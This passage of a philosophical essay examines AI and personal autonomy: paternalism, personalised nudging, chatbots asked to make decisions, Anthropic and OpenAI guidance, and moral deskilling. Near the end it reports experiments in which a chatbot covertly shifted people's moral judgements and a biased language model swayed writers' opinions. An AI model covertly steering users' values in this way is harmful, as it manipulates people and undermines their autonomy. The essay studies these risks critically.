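| Paternalism | A health tracker imposes its own idea of wellbeing | It does not interfere with her decision about what is best for her |
| Cognitive heteronomy | A user defers to a system instead of forming her own judgement | It supports her autonomy and discourages deference |
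| Denial of preferred labels | Software "predicts" a person's gender | It allows others to see her as she defines herself |

The kinds of violation are not always easy to tell apart. The blog post describes a recommender system without meaningful alternatives as an example of coercion, while the paper classifies a music service that lacks someone's favourite niche genre as a shortage of cultural resources rather than direct disrespect. The difference matters because one company can add an opt-out button but cannot make a culture more varied by itself.

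Paternalism is the violation that people most often defend. Drawing on the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that interfering with someone for her own good requires at least four conditions:

- Without the interference, she would face a substantial and preventable harm or loss of benefit.
- The interference is highly likely to prevent it.
- The likely benefits outweigh the risks and harms of interfering.
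- No less restrictive interference would secure the benefit.

Prunkl gives the example of a car that takes over when the driver begins a risky manoeuvre. A likely crash is a substantial harm, but the car must also be good at preventing it, and suddenly taking control creates its own dangers. If there is time, the car should warn the driver first. The hardest question is how much weight to give the loss of autonomy itself. A ban on mountaineering would save lives, but whether it is justified depends almost entirely on how much we think climbers lose when someone else decides for them. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that the reasons for a paternalistic nudge should fit the person's own reasonable interests, and that she should be told those reasons openly if she asks.

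### Clicks, statistics and explanations

A system can also fail to respect people because it relies on the wrong information about them. Recommender systems mostly learn from clicks, which show what people want now but not what they want to want. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to stop wanting cigarettes. A gaming addict who is trying to quit may similarly get recommendations for the latest games. A "do not show me this kind of content" button would help, although the addict may not press it during a craving. A system that guessed he wanted to quit and hid the games without being asked would risk paternalism.

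Some critics object more broadly that predicting from group statistics treats a person merely as a member of a group and so denies her individuality. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that nobody can avoid generalising, and that doing so is often morally acceptable. Following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, they argue that a decision treats someone as an individual if it draws on the morally relevant facts about her in enough detail, whether or not those facts are statistical. The software that rejected Ines for a gap in her employment record would fail this test if it could not distinguish a year spent nursing a parent from a year of not turning up to work.

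The reply defeats the claim that statistics are disrespectful in themselves, but it doesn't show that every sufficiently detailed prediction is acceptable. Laitinen and Sahlgren themselves give a counterexample. A democracy gives everyone a vote regardless of how they have voted before, and better forecasts of their votes would be no reason to change that.

Ines also has a reason to want to know why the software rejected her. As Laitinen and Sahlgren report, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that respect for autonomy gives people a claim to information about automated decisions, especially when the stakes are high. People need this information to act on their values and to understand and assess their situation. The claim is clearest when a system has restricted what someone can do and information would reduce the damage, though other considerations can defeat it. If Ines learned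 that the gap was the problem, she could explain it to a college or campaign against the rule. The program's source code would probably not help her. An explanation would improve her understanding more reliably than her options, because it would not create a training place if every college kept using the same software.

### Is a personalised nudge a new kind of influence?

An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudging" for software that steers people continuously, using data about each of them. Laitinen and Sahlgren think its degree and scope are what make it worrying, and that a recommendation remains a recommendation however personal or constant it is. Hypernudging can undermine autonomy if it is opaque, but they regard opacity as a fault that designers can remove. They also agree with the philosopher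 John Danaher that "we are not slaves to AI assistance", because people usually have some control over whether and how they use it.

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that opacity is hard to remove because personalisation causes it. When every bottle of soda has the same health warning, the public can see the policy and argue about it. If the warning appears on your screen but not on mine, we have no shared experience to discuss. Koralus thinks a general notice that an AI system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. He also doubts that people can simply decline to use AI when they are competing with others who use it.

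Koralus's other main argument is that nudging can impede learning. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works, and the world can change. In much of the twentieth century, many employees could safely accept whatever pension they were given, but that habit harmed them once pension systems changed. A default fund may help today's employees and still leave them less able to adapt when conditions change again. If AI systems filtered most decisions, people would rarely examine the options a system's model ruled out, so they would be less likely to discover that the model was wrong. People also discover some of their values by making decisions, so an assistant that steers those decisions could even influence whether they keep using it. Koralus fears that nudging on this scale would become "soft totalitarianism".

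The argument about transparency is a good objection to judging nudges one at a time, because each nudge could be visible to the person who receives it while the pattern across millions of users stayed hidden. But this loss of transparency may not be inevitable, since an auditor with access to a company's records could compare what different users saw.

Doubts about whether nudges work are a problem for Koralus as well as for his opponents. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudging, holds that nudges are inevitable because every choice comes in some frame. Koralus responds by citing a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If the analysis is right, it is less clear that nudges could control a population. Personalised nudges might work much better, but Koralus gives no measurements of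 their effect. His argument about learning depends less on the strength of nudges, because people who let a system filter their options miss the same lessons even if the system barely steers their choices.

Koralus proposes an assistant that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the central questions about a topic but lets them reach answers different from her own. He argues that a change of mind can remain a person's own even if someone else raised the question that led to it. The test is whether the change brings the person closer to "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which their judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions.

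In one of Koralus's examples, a hurried customer of a food delivery app would normally order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after long reflection. A banner showing the day's most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders that instead. The banner may be accurate, but the customer's choice would not survive his own questions. Koralus thinks an AI assistant should help people reach choices that would survive such questions, without burdening them with every possible one. He also wants users to own their assistants, keep their data private and choose between competing sets of questions from different communities.

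Choosing which questions to ask people still steers them. Koralus admits that a tutor's own opinions affect which questions she raises, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. He answers that the assistant must itself seek the truth, but a user would find this hard to verify. A user could also choose the questions that a community of conspiracy theorists asks, and end up with judgements that are stable only because nobody there asks questions that would challenge them.

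### Asking a chatbot to decide

Suppose Ines has worked through the figures and thought about teaching for months. She tells a chatbot to choose between the hospital and the training course, and says she will do whatever it picks. The chatbot ought to discourage this deference under Laitinen and Sahlgren's norm on cognitive heteronomy. But their norm on paternalism says it ought not to interfere with her decision about what is best for her, and she has decided that an outside verdict is best. A refusal would not prevent her from getting one, because she could toss a coin. But refusing for her own good would imply that she cannot judge how to make up her mind, and another of their norms forbids sending people that message.

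The paper offers ways to weigh these norms, though it does not rank them. Deliberate, uncoerced delegation can itself be an autonomous act. Laitinen and Sahlgren also borrow from Floridi and colleagues the idea of "meta-autonomy", the power to decide which decisions to make oneself. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they give important matters more weight, so restricting someone's religion violates her autonomy, while a red traffic light hardly affects it.

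On this view, a chatbot can simply pick a film for Ines. If she asks about a career, it could recommend one, give reasons based on what she has told it, and name the facts that would change its answer. She would get an answer that she could still check. The case for discouraging her from relying on the chatbot would be stronger if she handed over every important decision, particularly if doing so weakened her judgement.

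### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

AI companies now publish rules for how their systems should treat users' choices. In the rules for Claude, Askell and colleagues say it should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Askell and colleagues consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson unless they have said they want to improve.

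They also want Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people. But they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Ines could therefore expect Claude to give a frank opinion and also make the case for the other option. Claude would have to guess from the conversation whether she would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on it, which even researchers find hard to establish.

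OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives more weight to explicit instructions. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Nobody can override OpenAI's hard rules, but users can change many default behaviours. OpenAI says it chose this approach because it values human autonomy, and that it would be judging morality for everyone if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society. In one example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user for an ethical justification. The same reasoning favours giving Ines the verdict she asks for.

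OpenAI is stricter about emotional reliance. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 it added a section to the Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed the section at the "root" level, so users cannot switch it off, even if they have thought carefully about the kind of support they want. Askell and colleagues would let Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. OpenAI's rule is more paternalistic, but outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows it.

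OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people and considers it a serious bug if training teaches a model to behave inconsistently with the Spec, which fits the idea of an ought-to-be norm. By contrast, Askell and colleagues write mainly for Claude and speak of its duties, such as a strong duty not to deceive. Laitinen and Sahlgren would reject that language for current systems if Anthropic meant it literally. Askell and colleagues say they use human terms partly because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

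Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI has released test scenarios for checking its models' behavior against the Spec. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from the month before Anthropic published this constitution, so their study cannot show whether it has changed how Claude responds to people who want it to decide for them.

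## Does relying on AI weaken people's capacity to judge for themselves?

A chatbot could give someone honest, balanced advice every time they ask and still leave them with less practice in making decisions. Some philosophers fear that people who hand over enough decisions to AI will lose the ability to make them well. The best-known version of this argument concerns moral judgement. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Shannon Vallor (2013) warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose skills of moral perception and judgement, or never develop them, because technology removes the practice that builds them.

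### From practice to practical wisdom

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. A child becomes honest by telling the truth again and again, at first by copying someone who is already honest. With practice she learns whom to tell, when, in what way and how much. Aristotle called the ability to see and do what a particular situation morally requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Moral skill does not guarantee virtue, since a person can use it unreliably or for selfish reasons. But someone without the skill will often do the wrong thing, even if she wants to do right. If machines take over the decisions people practise on, people may lose the skill, and practical wisdom with it. Others may never acquire the skill, which Charles Ess calls "no-skilling".

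The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that automation and the division of work into small tasks moved skill from craftsmen to managers and engineers. He objected mainly that workers lost control over production to their employers. Vallor is more concerned with the loss of the skill itself. People regret the decline of handicrafts even when factories make equally good products, because they think it is good that human beings can make beautiful and useful things. She holds that moral skills have much more of this kind of value, so their loss would matter even if machines made better moral decisions than people do.

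Vallor's main example is automated weapons. Armies often promise to keep a human "on the loop", meaning that a supervisor can veto the machine's decisions. But some systems allow only a fraction of a second for the veto, and one person may have to watch dozens or hundreds of drones. Vallor also asks how the supervisor would learn to judge. Suppose software detects an intrusion into a government network and prompts an officer to approve a counter-attack. To overrule the software wisely, the officer needs to have made many such decisions and learned from her mistakes. The first supervisors may have this experience from the time before automation, but their successors will not.

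In 2015 Vallor extended the argument to new media and care robots. New media threaten moral skill by capturing attention. Someone who checks his phone throughout a conversation may miss the signs that a friend is upset, and so get less practice in noticing them. Vallor had already argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* that looking after vulnerable people can have moral value for the carer. A man who nurses his mother may learn patience that he would not learn if a robot did everything. But a robot that only lifted her out of bed might leave him less tired and more patient.

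Vallor accepts that technology can also improve skills. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and she thinks software could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers or give them feedback on their decisions. In her view, whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it and is an empirical question. Rigid rules and decision trees can deskill soldiers even without machines. In the past, automation eventually created new fields for human expertise, but in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) she warned that present technical, political and economic conditions may prevent it from doing so again.

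This is an argument about virtue, which autonomy does not require, since a swindler can run his life by values of his own. But moral skills also matter to autonomy, because they are part of the competence people need to examine their values and act on them. For example, a woman may want to be generous but be unable to tell whether her brother is desperate for money or taking advantage of her. She will often fail to act as she herself thinks best. Losing such skills would not entitle anyone to take over her decisions, as long as she stays above the threshold of ability that Laitinen and Sahlgren set.

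### Can people learn moral skill elsewhere?

Sigurd Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor's argument assumes military virtue is a separate kind of virtue, which soldiers can learn only in war. If military courage is just courage applied to war, a decent person brings most of the moral ability she needs to the control room, though she may still have to learn new practical skills to understand what is happening.

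Hovd gives two reasons to reject the assumption that only experience of war teaches people to judge it. First, if it were true, civilians could not oversee an army, and the United States Congress would be as unqualified as Vallor's drone supervisor. Second, most soldiers see too little combat to develop a virtue from it alone. Hovd illustrates this with one of Vallor's examples, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968 by landing between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. Hovd points out that Thompson had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church.

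The example shows that moral skill can carry over from ordinary life to war, but it doesn't solve all of the supervisor's problems. Thompson could see what the troops were doing and had time to act, whereas an officer with the same upbringing might see only symbols on a screen and have half a second to respond. She might also not know what a proportionate cyber-attack is, since her upbringing would not have taught her that.

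Hovd's objection applies well to professions outside the army, such as nursing and law, whose members also bring moral abilities from the rest of their lives. It is less reassuring about chatbots. Thompson learned from his family and community, but people now ask chatbots about their partners, parents and quarrels, so AI could reduce practice in the settings where Hovd thinks people acquire moral skill. This would happen only if people handed over many of these decisions, or started doing so early in life.

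Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in institutions than in individuals' characters. He compares it to basketball, where the NBA widened the lane under the basket from 6 to 12 feet in 1951. This made tall players such as George Mikan less effective, even though their abilities had not changed. Similarly, drone strikes involved less money, fewer personnel and less political risk than earlier air strikes, so the United States could carry out more of them. Each strike might look limited and proportionate, while the people below lived in constant fear. An operator who judged single strikes well could miss this, and Hovd thinks the people most likely to be deskilled are military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

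Hovd sees little wrong with moving ethical knowledge from professionals into procedures and technology, as long as the institution keeps that knowledge. This may be true of an army or a hospital, whose purpose is to serve other people, but it is not true of a person's own life. If Ines's assistant could work out what mattered to her and she could not, her life might go smoothly, but she would no longer be governing it.

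### Choosing to delegate and staying able to choose

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), John Danaher asks separately whether people who rely on AI still choose autonomously and whether they lose abilities. Even someone who follows a single unexplained recommendation usually decides for herself to defer and understands her reasons. Danaher sees a serious problem only if she starts deferring without thinking.

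Danaher accepts that people tend to get worse at tasks they stop doing. He describes an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues in which people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some used software that showed which moves were allowed, and they were faster at first. But those who worked without this help later solved the puzzle more efficiently, and eight months afterwards they remembered better how to solve it.

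Danaher argues that such losses are often harmless. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests savings. He no longer keeps track in his head, but he saves more money and never enjoyed the task. Poverty also takes up mental capacity, some of which an AI assistant could free for other problems. He advises people to maintain an ability if using it is valuable in itself, or if they are likely to be without the assistant.

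This advice leaves out the abilities people need to delegate well. Ines freely chose to rely on her assistant, but once she can no longer compare pensions, her decision to keep trusting it is still voluntary and less informed than before. A series of autonomous choices can therefore leave a person less autonomous. Ines would not foresee this by applying Danaher's two conditions, because she never enjoyed comparing pensions and the assistant is always available.

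Sharma and colleagues distinguish losing celestial navigation from losing the skills people need to judge by their own values. Few sailors can now find their way by the stars, but a sailor with satellite navigation still chooses the port and can see whether she has arrived. If she could no longer work out where she wanted to go, or whether the place she had reached suited her purposes, a better navigation system would not help. Most skills fall in between. Someone planning for retirement does not need to calculate compound interest by hand, but she does need to understand what a smaller pension would mean for her old age.

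### Autonomy within a domain of skill

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study "domain-specific autonomy", meaning autonomy within one area of skill, in *Autonomy by Design*. They focus on people such as doctors and judges who use AI to help them make decisions. They don't regard every loss of skill as a problem. A programmer who has become worse at coding alone may still be better off if he produces better code with an AI assistant.

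One concern is that AI systems rarely give signs of failure. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing is about to spoil a scan. But an AI system's wrong answers may sound as confident as its right ones. People need some feeling of doubt to know when to stop and think, and without it they may trust the system too much or too little. This can affect a doctor on her first day with a new system, while she still has all her medical knowledge. Later, she may also lose some of that knowledge and her confidence in her own judgement, which would make her even less likely to overrule a mistake.

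Buijsman and colleagues also worry that people's values may shift without their noticing. They cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model biased for or against social media. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the model's bias. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the model detected its bias, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They expect small shifts to accumulate over years of use, but the experiment doesn't show this because it measured opinions on one subject soon after the writing task.

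Institutions can also prevent people from acting on good judgement, which supports Hovd's view that individual skill is only part of the problem. The NarxCare system, for example, predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A doctor who knows exactly what her patient needs may therefore not dare to prescribe it, and so lose some of her agency even though she has kept her competence.

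### What researchers have measured

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites a 2025 study of experienced doctors at several hospitals. After their hospitals began using AI routinely, the doctors found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4 per cent before.

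*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to reading this as a loss of skill. The study was observational and included only 19 doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a study of this size could miss a modest decline. The result justifies a larger study, but it does not establish that AI made the doctors worse.

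Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* reassures readers that pilots with autopilots still know how to fly. But the evidence from aviation suggests that the skills most at risk are the ones a supervisor needs most, and they are closer to practical wisdom than handling the controls is.

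Buijsman and colleagues collect studies from other professions. As financial professionals relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers and about how to work unaided. Auditors who had mostly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Students who had used AI prompts to review each other's work wrote shorter, more generic comments once they lost the prompts. The student study shows that they depended on the prompts, but it doesn't show that they lost a skill they once had.

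Recent experiments have tested whether AI can change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and another four with a neutral chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction only after the persuasive conversations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI model's moral views can sway people when it gives reasons for them. People in both experiments may have changed their minds without becoming worse at moral reasoning, so the results are evidence about authenticity more than competence.

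Researchers have so far measured losses of technical skill, but have not shown that using AI causes a loss of moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. One difficulty is that researchers have no agreed score for good moral judgement, whereas they can measure some technical skills directly, for example by counting the adenomas a doctor finds. They could instead test whether people notice who a decision affects, what facts are missing and which of their own values conflict. Testing people without AI's help before and after a year of using it, and comparing them with people who had not used it, could show whether these abilities had declined.

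The size of any effect would also depend on how much people delegate. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found in an experiment with 302 people that participants were more willing to let AI check whether someone had followed moral rules (average preference for AI 46.9) than to let it make moral decisions (34.5). However, people who say they want to make moral decisions themselves may still ask a chatbot who is right in a quarrel, as some of the users Sharma and colleagues studied did.

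### Keeping the skill in use

Buijsman and colleagues report that current techniques for explaining an AI system's answers have not helped people to accept right answers or reject wrong ones more often. They suggest warnings that give users a specific reason for doubt. For example, software could alert a doctor when a patient is unlike those in the system's training data, or when some of the painkillers on a patient's record were for a pet.

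Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people a task of their own instead of having them correct a machine's work. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 per cent when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. By contrast, a Swedish breast-screening trial replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system that read the scans independently. Screening became more sensitive, and the remaining radiologist still read every scan without AI. Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues propose that people regularly practise without the system, much as pilots already do in training.

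To protect people's values, they suggest systems that adapt to each user's values and "positive friction", such as a pause that prompts a user to reflect. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether warnings and friction work. Adaptive systems could also hold users to their old preferences, a risk that Schiller and colleagues raised.

Moral skill may be harder to maintain through training. Vallor doubts that simulators can produce real virtue, because they lack the detail and moral seriousness of real situations. She would rather limit automated warfare to situations in which human judgement consistently fails with terrible results, and leave other decisions to soldiers. In private life, people can practise on the decisions they already face. Someone who has hurt a friend could write her own apology before asking a chatbot what the apology is missing. She would then work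 out for herself what she did wrong and what her friend needed to hear, and still benefit from the chatbot's advice.
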